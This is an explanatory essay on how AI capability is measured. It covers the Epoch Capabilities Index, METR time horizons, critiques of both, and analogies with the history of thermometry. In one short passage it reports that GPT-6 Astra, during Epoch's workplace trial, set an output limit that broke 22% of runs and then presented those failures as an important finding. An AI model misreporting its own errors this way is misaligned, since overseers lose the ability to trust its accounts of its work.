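Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark and scored 50%, while a new model took only a hard benchmark and scored 73%. We can't tell from these scores how far apart the models are without knowing how much harder the second benchmark is. Now suppose a third model took both and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one.

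To keep the arithmetic simple, let both slopes be 1 and set the difficulty of the easy benchmark to 0. Solving the equation for the gap between capability and difficulty gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score. The rest follows in four steps:

1. The old model's 50% means a gap of 0 from the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.
2. The third model's 88% means a gap of about 2, so its capability is 2.
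3. The third model's 27% on the hard benchmark means a gap of about −1, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3.
4. The new model's 73% means a gap of about 1 from the hard benchmark, so its capability is 4.

The new model is four units ahead of the old one. The equation also predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old model 5% on the hard one, which anyone with access to both models could check.

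The whole comparison depends on the third model. If its developer had trained it on the answers to the easy benchmark, it would look too capable, the hard benchmark would look too hard, and the new model's estimate would be too high. Scores from one shared model also aren't enough to estimate the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put the new model at 3.

Epoch reduces these risks by using many overlapping models and including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The overlap is smallest at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

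No set of values reproduces every score in real data, so Ho and colleagues picked the values that gave the smallest total squared error. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which finds a range of plausible values for each model. It publishes the average and a 90% interval, which for o1 are 142.7 and 140.9 to 143.7.

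### Choosing the zero and the size of a point

Like other scales built with item response theory, the index has no natural zero or step size. If every capability and difficulty is multiplied by five and every slope is divided by five, the predictions stay the same. The data determine the scale only up to a shift and a stretch, so somebody has to choose the zero and the step size.

Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If those two were the old and new models in the example, the figures would change like this:

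| | Easy benchmark at 0, slopes of 1 | Old model at 130, new model at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 130 |
| Third model | 2 | 140 |
| New model | 4 | 150 |
| Easy benchmark | 0 | 130 |
| Hard benchmark | 3 | 145 |
| Slopes | 1 | 0.2 |

Anders Celsius made the same kind of choice in 1742, when he put the boiling point of water at 0 and the freezing point at 100. Others later reversed the scale. The equation used by Ho and colleagues also allows a reversal, since multiplying everything by a negative number fits the data equally well. Epoch rules this out by requiring positive slopes.

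On a scale like this, people can take ratios of differences but not of the readings themselves. Water at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as water at 10 °C, and a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. But the third model in the table is halfway between the other two in both columns. Ho and colleagues suggest describing progress through such differences, using "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" as the unit. By that measure, o1-mini was about half a jump better than GPT-4.

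Epoch's fixed points are harder to reproduce than the Celsius scale's. Any laboratory can freeze water, but outsiders can test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a new benchmark only while Anthropic lets them use it. Epoch says it may revisit its two fixed points as new models arrive. Because Epoch fits all the data together, new results can also slightly shift a model's score even if nobody has retested that model.

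The two anchor models' positions on the scale have no uncertainty, just as the metal prototype had a mass of exactly one kilogram while it defined the unit. The interval for any other model describes the uncertainty in its position relative to the anchors.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the index in the autumn of 2026 with a score of 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable beat it in software engineering, 167 to 164.

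Epoch calculates these separate scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculating only the models' capabilities, using benchmarks from one field. Fable's 167 therefore means that it did as well on software as expected for a model with a general score of 167. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using such scores to compare long-term progress between fields, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Astra's 170 and 164 show that it is stronger in mathematics than its general score would suggest, but not that AI has advanced further in mathematics than in software.

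Astra's overall lead of two points is smaller than the intervals Epoch published for o1, o3 and other leading models of 2024 and 2025, which were about three to five points wide. Fable's advantage in software is easier to believe, because it fits a longer pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better on software than their general scores implied. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores.

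The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and this growth does not depend on small gaps between rivals. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5 a little over a year after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the pace had roughly held.

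Ho and colleagues also tested whether an index could give early warning of a sudden acceleration. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so they recommend it as a prompt for further investigation. On the real data, it found that progress became 1.95 times faster around April 2024.

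### Indexes inside METR and Anthropic

METR, best known for the time horizon, now has an index too, called the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues include it in their November update, and an appendix explains how they model it. METR evidently sees room for both approaches.

Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for internal use. *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, describes a version that covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. This is the same problem as the missing third model in the example above. Two indexes can use the same equation and still be on different scales, like thermometers whose makers chose different fixed points.

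METR has used Anthropic's index, the AECI, to study whether AI is speeding up AI research, which bears on one of Anthropic's safety thresholds. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR thinks AI probably caused much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. The scale's arbitrary zero and step size don't affect this result, because shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the ratio of two growth rates. The comparison is valid only if a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

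Outsiders can't easily check the figure, though, because most of the benchmarks behind the AECI are private. By contrast, Epoch publishes its data, and Ho and colleagues released their code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers.

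### What a score of 166 means

Epoch AI calls absolute values of the Epoch Capabilities Index "meaningless by themselves". Supporters accept this limitation in exchange for a scale that needs no human timing. Similarly, the astronomers who surveyed the meridian for the metre covered France with a chain of triangles, but the angles alone could give only the chain's shape, not its size. They therefore also measured two baselines on the ground with metal rods. METR's human times set its scale as those baselines did for the survey, and the index has no equivalent.

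Users can give a score some meaning by converting it into results on familiar tests. For example, GPT-5 mini scores about 142. It solved 78% of a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% of FrontierMath, according to data Epoch AI publishes to help readers interpret the index. A reader who knows those tests learns something about models that score near 142. But this conversion relies on the same benchmarks that went into the index, and it will be less useful once they saturate.

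The other option is to convert the index into time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both an index score and a time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR's figure was 2 hours 17 minutes.

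This is good evidence that the two methods measure much the same thing, because the index doesn't use data on how long tasks take people. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. But anyone who uses that conversion is again relying on METR's human completion times.

An employer can't learn from either conversion whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

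## Third view: AI capability is too varied to have a unit

Some critics think "capability" is a loose name for many different abilities, and that it has no unit for the same reason that being a good parent has none. They see this as a deeper problem than Hong's result, which a supporter of Epoch's index can answer by saying that office work is harder than the tests.

### Stevens's four scales and Michell's complaint

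In 1932 a British scientific association asked a committee of physicists and psychologists whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. Its members still disagreed when they reported eight years later. The physicist Norman Campbell held that measurement depends on something like addition, such as laying two rods end to end, which nobody can do with two sensations.

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had examined, replied in 1946 with a broader definition. Measurement, for Stevens, meant assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and different rules give four types of scale:

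| Type | What the numbers show | What one can change without losing information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any number for any other | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Their order | Any stretching that keeps the order | Places in a race |
| Interval | Also the size of differences | The zero and the unit | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Also how many times larger | The unit only | Kilograms |

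Suppose three successive models score 140, 150 and 160. If the scores are on an interval scale, progress was steady. If they are only ordinal, scores of 140, 141 and 160 would be just as correct because they preserve the ranking, but progress would appear to speed up. Any claim that AI is accelerating therefore needs at least an interval scale, and a claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another needs a ratio scale.

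Stevens's definition let psychologists call their test scores measurements. Since the 1990s the Australian psychologist Joel Michell has criticized them for assuming that intelligence is a quantity, with differences that add up as lengths do. This is a hypothesis that could be false, and Michell thinks psychologists should have tested it before building instruments. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to test for additive structure by examining how two factors, such as a person's ability and a question's difficulty, jointly order the results, but few psychologists adopted the method.

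Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that the numbers on an AI capability scale must mirror a real relation between systems, such as "at least as capable as". That relation is hard to establish when GPT-6 Astra is better at mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 at software, because someone must first decide how much each subject counts. Even a ranking of models with different strengths therefore depends partly on choice.

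### The argument that capability has "no good y-axis"

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) applies these doubts to charts of AI progress. Getting from a test result to a capability takes two inferences, first from the score to the skill that the test measures, and then from that skill to whatever people care about. Rough links are good enough for a ranking, but not for working out how much better one performer is than another. If one pupil gets six sums right out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better. Lewis also uses football as an example. Speed helps a footballer, and a stopwatch measures it on a ratio scale, yet sprint times can't show how much better Zinedine Zidane was than an average professional.

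The Epoch index converts scores into capability with an S-shaped logistic curve, and the choice of curve determines how much each gain in score is worth. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes a gain from 50% to 73% worth 1 unit of capability and an equal gain from 73% to 96% worth 2.2, while a straight line makes them worth the same. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom. Lewis points out that it fitted the data just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4% for the logistic curve. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone which gain was bigger. Lewis concedes that swapping the curves would barely alter the overall picture, and is more worried about the benchmarks themselves.

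Benchmark designers write tests that separate the models of the day. Since 2024 they have produced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calculates that these newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. METR's suite has a similar change of tests, from software tasks lasting seconds to longer ones. Both scales show progress speeding up in 2024. Lewis suspects that both may reflect the change of tests rather than a change in the models, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. The newer tests could instead be better at telling models apart, in which case the index correctly accounts for their steeper slopes. But if Lewis is right, the agreement between the two scales is weaker support for an acceleration than it looks.

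Time horizons have a true zero and real multiples, but Lewis thinks they lead to absurd conclusions about capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If minutes were units of capability, that upgrade would have added more capability than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks this happens because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability show up as exponential growth in time horizons.

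METR's supporters can avoid the absurdity by counting doublings. The upgrade is then about 1.3 doublings, a small part of the progress since 2019. But they can then no longer read the scale simply in hours, and they have to assume that every doubling is an equal advance. Michell wanted that kind of assumption tested.

### Witkin's case against the METR graph

Lewis mostly accepts METR's data but objects to the conclusions people draw from them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the data too, and concludes that nobody can learn anything meaningful from the chart. The criticisms concern METR's original 2025 suite, which METR has since revised.

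METR recruited its human testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, so Witkin thinks most had a reason to go slowly. The human times came from 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. When METR gave some of its own software issues to outside testers and to the engineers who maintained the code, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin also checked 35 of the suite's task families and found that 11 had public solutions, which models could have seen in training.

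The effect of hourly pay is a guess, because METR didn't time the same tasks under another pay scheme. METR did find that maintainers were faster than newcomers to the codebase, but it says its horizons refer to newcomers. The horizon is therefore still meaningful, though less relevant to an employer with experienced staff.

Witkin's best argument concerns the trend. Suppose a specialist would need 30 minutes for METR's one-hour tasks but only two hours for its ten-hour tasks. Models that went from the shorter tasks to the longer ones in a year would have improved tenfold by METR's times but only fourfold by the specialist's, so the doubling time would be six months instead of 3.6. ErnestScribbler's check of the trend could not rule out this kind of error, which grows with task length. Witkin goes too far, however, in saying that the uncertainty in the human times can't be calculated because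 the same people did several tasks. Statisticians routinely allow for repeated measurements of one person, though they can't use an interval to correct for a biased choice of people.

Witkin would have given more prominence to another result in METR's paper. METR rated its tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", meant to capture how real work differs from tests, and no model from early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Scores on a newer test, the Remote Labor Index, have risen since then. It gives agents real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, with help from a better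 scaffold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Models can evidently improve at messy work, though the same models are much further along on self-contained programming tasks.

### How much results differ between fields

A reader commenting on Witkin's article cited a comparison of fields that METR published in July 2025, which converted the results of other benchmarks into time horizons. The best models of the time had horizons of an hour or more on many tests of reasoning and coding, but only about two minutes on tests where an agent operates a computer through its screen, perhaps because the agents had poor tools. Across all the tests, horizons differed more than a hundredfold. But they were growing exponentially in most fields, which the reader took as evidence against critics who had expected the trend to be limited to software.

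Workplace evidence suggests that a single scale with a conversion factor for each field won't be enough, though it would be if fields differed only in level. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 models on 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience of each task estimated how long it takes and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9, where 7 means a manager would accept the work without edits. Overall, 60% of answers scored 7 or higher.

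Task length affected success far less than in METR's suite. A tenfold increase in length lowered predicted success from 60% to about 53%, compared with a drop from 60% to 19% on the curve METR fitted for GPT-5. Some of the difference may come from the method. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, and the researchers had used GPT-4 to screen out tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to save much time.

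On a flat curve, a small gain in success rate doubles the length of task a model can handle. Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's 3.6, but a doubling on their curve takes a gain of only about two percentage points. On GPT-5's curve it takes about 14 points, from 50% to 64%. Two fields can therefore have the same doubling time while the share of work done rises several times as fast in one as in the other.

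In about half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically detectable link between task length and success. Where success really doesn't depend on length, no task length separates what a model can do from what it can't, so the model has no time horizon. Other kinds of difficulty must matter more there. They also found that larger models did better mainly on short tasks, while newer models improved by about the same amount at every length.

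The same study also contains evidence for a general scale. Average success on the parts of jobs that involve text ranged only from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, and newer models were better across the board. If AI's abilities were as unrelated as the third view can make them sound, the averages should have been further apart.

### Epoch's trial on its own work

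Epoch's trial is smaller but closer to a real job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would have, and one attempt without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. That doesn't make either model 65% of an employee, because the missing requirements may be the hardest ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models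 it was testing. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read, even though it had been given many examples of Epoch's house style.

Three weeks later Hong repeated the exercise with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard. That result is compatible with a single scale, since all six could also fail a very hard test of a single ability. The pattern of failures is harder to reconcile with a single scale, because the models did well on coding and data analysis but badly on work that called for judgment, as they had on METR's judgment tasks. However, the trial included too few tasks, from only one employer, to show how general the pattern is.

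The trial also has a built-in bias. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready.

### Why a single scale can still work

Supporters of an index can reply that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Lewis accepts this, and accepts that rankings roughly work, but disputes how much the correlations prove. A common factor can put models in order without making the steps between them equal.

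Lewis adds that the common factor may exist because today's language models are so alike. People who do well on one intelligence test also tend to do well on others, but Lewis expects this pattern to weaken if models took those tests or people took AI benchmarks. An index built on similar models could therefore fail on a system built differently.

Supporters can also reply more modestly that a unit can be useful without covering everything people call capability, as long as people specify what it covers. Materials engineers have relied on such units for more than a century.

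Hardness can mean resistance to scratches, dents or wear, and which of two materials is harder can depend on the test. In 1812 the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs ranked minerals by which ones scratch which, with talc at 1 and diamond at 10. Corundum is at 9, but diamond resists indentation several times better than corundum does. Factories needed finer distinctions between metals, so from about 1900 engineers developed indentation tests such as Rockwell's.

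Each method has its own scale. For hard steel, a Rockwell machine uses a diamond cone, and the "C" scale starts at 100 and subtracts one point for every 0.002 mm that the main load drives the cone in. The "B" scale, for softer metals, uses a ball and a lighter load, and starts at 130. The Vickers number is the force divided by the area of the dent left by a diamond pyramid. Engineers include the scale in the result, as in "60 HRC", and they don't read 60 HRC as twice as hard as 30 HRC. Conversion tables between scales are approximate and hold only for particular materials, so a table for steel can give wrong answers for copper.

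Factories nevertheless use hardness tests to check whether heat treatment worked. For many steels, they can also use them to estimate tensile strength fairly well without pulling a sample apart. Engineers made these tests useful without agreeing on what hardness is, by standardising each procedure and learning from long experience what a reading implies for a given material and use.

By this standard, a time horizon for a named suite of software tasks is a respectable kind of unit, but AI evaluators lack long experience of what a benchmark result implies for actual work. Mertens and colleagues' workplace data and Epoch's trial are early attempts to find out, and so far the relationship varies by kind of work.

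AI developers can also train models on tasks that resemble the tests. Case-hardened gears, which have a hard surface over a softer core, are a rough parallel. A Rockwell test on the surface correctly measures the hardness there but not in the core, so the designer also specifies how deep the hardening must go. AI developers publish no comparable figure for how far a model's skill extends beyond the kinds of task it trained on.

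### What critics would measure instead

One alternative is to publish a profile of separate results. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering, so a company choosing a programming tool would do better to ignore the overall score. A civil service would choose different fields from Kan and colleagues, who picked those where they expect the best models to have the most impact and left out government and real estate.

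Another approach is to test AI on the work people do in their jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes choosing tasks that people do regularly and periodically testing how well AI does them. This suits employers, who mainly want to know which tasks to hand over to AI. The results are hard to compare between workplaces because each chooses its own tasks and standards.

Lewis would rely most on economic results and on evidence about specific dangers. Money already has a unit, and people care about unemployment even without a theory of capability. To find out whether AI is making cyberattacks worse, for example, one can look at incidents, insurance premiums and newly reported software flaws.

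These figures have causes other than AI, as Lewis admits, and they don't move together. AI companies' revenues have grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to find. In METR's own studies, AI tools went from slowing programmers down by about 20% to speeding them up by perhaps 20%, while time horizons rose from about one hour to five. Direct measures also record harm only after it has begun, so they are of limited use in deciding whether to release a model.

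## Are equal steps on the scale equal amounts of capability?

An eighteenth-century thermometer maker marked the glass at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal parts. The parts were equal in length, but they were equal steps of temperature only if the liquid expanded evenly. Different liquids gave different answers. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, compares three of them in degrees Celsius:

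| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a mercury thermometer shows a bath warming by 25 degrees an hour for four hours, while an alcohol thermometer shows it warming by 22, 22, 26 and then 30 degrees. Observers using either thermometer would agree that the bath is getting hotter, but only the one using alcohol would report that the warming was speeding up. People who argue over whether AI progress is accelerating may likewise disagree because they are using different scales.

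To find out how mercury expands as it gets hotter, one has to measure its temperature, which already requires a thermometer. Nobody could look up the true temperature instead.

### How thermometers got equal degrees

Even the fixed points of the temperature scale were hard to establish. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo (2026) recounts that the best thermometers in 1776 differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Steam at a stated pressure turned out to be the more reliable standard.

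The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers between the fixed points by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. The mixture should be exactly halfway between the two temperatures, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, so De Luc concluded that it was the best liquid for thermometers.

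De Luc's test assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. De Luc's check of the thermometer depended on a theory of heat that could only be tested with a thermometer.

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, since a type can't be right if two examples of it disagree. At a temperature that the air thermometer put at 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 °C and one made with another read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. This was a reason to prefer air, but it didn't prove that air expands evenly, since thermometers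 can agree with each other and still be uneven. NYU's notes also show that a thermometer filled with a different gas read nearly 3 °C lower than the air thermometer at about 320 °C.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a definition that doesn't depend on any substance. A heat engine takes in heat *Q*₁ from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives out the remainder, *Q*₂, to something cold. On Kelvin's final scale the two temperatures of a perfect engine are in the ratio

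*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂.

In theory every perfect engine gives the same ratio, whatever its material. Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Kelvin and James Joule used experiments on expanding gases to work out how far real gas thermometers depart from the scale. The nineteenth-century paper *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits them with showing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the scale in practice. Chang uses the term epistemic iteration for this process, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to gain the knowledge they need to correct it.

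### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

METR draws its time-horizon chart on a scale where every doubling has the same height. In its equation, METR also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans lowers the logarithm of an AI system's odds of success by the same amount, whether the task grows from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. This is similar to assuming that mercury expands evenly with temperature.

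In a note on its method's limitations, METR (2026) expressed doubts about its curve and called for some kind of spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. Two months later, METR (2026) published Alexander Barry's comparison of several curves, including a separate spline for each AI system. None predicted held-out results better than METR's usual equation with one slope for all systems.

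Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, had more success by fitting one spline to all the systems together. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with two statistical models. Model 1 is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β*f*(log₂ *t*).

As in METR's equation, *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. α is the system's ability, and β is a slope common to all systems. The spline *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR in effect assumes that *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it curve but never decrease, so a longer task can't count as easier on average.

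Model 2 allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Each task's difficulty is the value of *f* plus one adjustment for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs at a task to end the same way. In METR's data, a system's runs at a task were all successes or all failures 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Eight runs at one task therefore provide much less information than single runs at eight tasks, so Model 2 gives them less weight.

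To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from a fit to the other four. They graded the predictions with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best by giving honest probabilities. Both models beat METR's single-slope equation in all twelve combinations of four such scores and three ways of weighting the tasks. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems the curves are nearly the same, and for most individual systems the difference is too small to be sure of.

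The fitted *f* is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. In METR's suite, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, as a simplification, that difficulty rises by one point with every doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it doesn't rise at all. If an AI system gained a point of ability every six months, its horizon would double every six months until it reached 2 minutes, jump to 30 minutes, and then go back to doubling every six months. The jump would look like a sudden burst of progress, even though ability had grown steadily.

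The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. METR assembled the suite from three collections, one of them a set of 66 very short tasks, so the stretch may reflect these tasks rather than software work in general. A second suite would show whether it does.

### Which claims about progress survive

The ranking of AI systems still holds, because a curve that never falls can't put a system with less ability above one with more. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall. The problem is comparing growth at different places on the scale.

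The points on METR's published chart are still spaced much as an ability scale would space them, though some are labelled with the wrong number of minutes. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities (α) from Model 2 and laid them over METR's horizons. The two were almost identical, with an *R*² of 0.996, and METR's horizons were visibly closer to these abilities than to Model 2's own horizons. The spacing matches because METR's equation, which has to fit tasks of every length, goes straight through the flat stretch.

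Equal steps of this kind of ability do have a definite meaning. Each step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. For example, a step that doubles the odds raises a 50% chance of success on one task to 67%, and a 20% chance on another to 33%.

METR's horizons began growing faster in 2024, when the leading systems were passing through the flat stretch or just beyond it. The flat stretch alone probably didn't cause this acceleration, because the systems' abilities, which don't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes, follow nearly the same path as the horizons.

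The change of tests that Lewis suspects is harder to rule out. In Lewis's account, a long task is roughly a chain of short actions that all have to succeed. If an AI system improves from 90% to 95% on each action, its chance of completing twenty in a row rises from 12% to 36%. In log-odds, that is nearly twice the gain on a single action. Steady progress would therefore appear to speed up as the tests moved from single actions to longer tasks. Models 1 and 2 don't correct for this because both use the same β for every task.

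A result in Barry's comparison suggests that short and long tasks do behave differently. METR had put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When Barry edited the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, although better performance shouldn't lower a measure of capability. The horizon fell because the model's few failures on easy tasks had made METR's fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

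Current AI systems are at the top of the scale, where doublings may not still be equal. Nguyen and Fithian's data include tasks of up to 30 hours, and their curve is nearly straight from half an hour upwards, so doubling times can reasonably be compared within that range. But METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months also relies on tasks of up to 200 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should keep to the same line, and *f* could become flat or unusually steep again. So it is less certain that progress has sped up beyond a horizon of about a day, which matters for any safety rule that depends on the speed of progress.

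Forecasts are even more fragile. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable trends to METR's data. The trends matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

How much progress has sped up can depend on the choice of scale. *METR Time Horizons* describes a change from roughly threefold to tenfold growth a year as progress becoming twice as fast. That is correct if progress is measured in doublings, which rose from about 1.7 to 3.3 a year. If it is measured in hours, progress speeds up continually at either growth rate, because each year adds more hours than the last.

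### Where the Epoch index gets its spacing

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use human time, so it avoids the problem of converting minutes into difficulty. Epoch fixes two anchor models at 130 and 150, but the spacing between them, and therefore which model belongs at 140, depends on the logistic curve. Epoch assumes this curve has the same shape for every benchmark apart from its position and slope.

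Lewis points out that without this assumption, the scale gives only the order of the models. The equal steps come from the assumption rather than the data, though the assumption isn't absurd and the order is useful on its own.

The benchmarks also have different slopes. On Epoch's figures, a one-point gain raises the odds of success by about 24% on the ARC-AGI puzzles but only 8% on WeirdML. A point on the index therefore has no common meaning in odds, unlike a unit of ability in Nguyen and Fithian's models. Lewis suggests that evaluators could in principle give it one by collecting benchmarks with identical slopes. Each point would then raise the odds of answering a benchmark question correctly by the same proportion, but that is still not the same as an equal gain in mathematical or programming ability.

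People's impressions don't always match the index's spacing either. In the original version, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was perhaps twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many users had found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that frequent releases had made the later jump less noticeable, or that they had too little data on the older models. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps are mostly a product of the method. Impressions are an unreliable measure, but nobody has a better one for deciding between these explanations.

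High correlations with other indexes can't show that equal steps on the ECI are equal amounts of capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95, across 118 model versions, between the ECI and an index built from different benchmarks. But according to Lewis, the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with its own ranking. Numbering the models from worst to best, which discards all the information about spacing, therefore gives a higher correlation than the second index does.

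Growth rates are a better check. In the same comparison, the best models improved by 1.24 standard deviations a year on one index and 1.16 on the other. But both indexes use item response theory, so comparing them is more like Regnault comparing two air thermometers than like checking them by a different method. Ho and colleagues' straight-line conversion from their index to the logarithm of the time horizon is somewhat more informative, because METR bases task difficulty on how long tasks take humans. But METR also uses a logistic curve, and if Lewis is right about the change of tests in 2024, both scales could be distorted in the same place.

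### Looking for scales that agree on spacing

A direct test would take three AI systems and divide the gap between the second and third by the gap between the first and second. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, so any two scales with equal steps should give the same result. The liquids in the opening table don't. When a mercury thermometer reads 25, 50 and 75, the ratio is 1 for mercury, about 1.2 for alcohol and about 1.5 for water.

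Thermometry also has an example of success. In 1837 the physicist Claude Pouillet compared three instruments in extreme cold, which relied on the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol, and the electric current from a junction of two metals. According to NYU's notes, the three effects were proportional to one another from the freezing point of water down to the temperature of a dry-ice paste. It would have been an odd coincidence for such different effects to be uneven in the same way. The agreement covered only that range, and alcohol's expansion is noticeably uneven above it.

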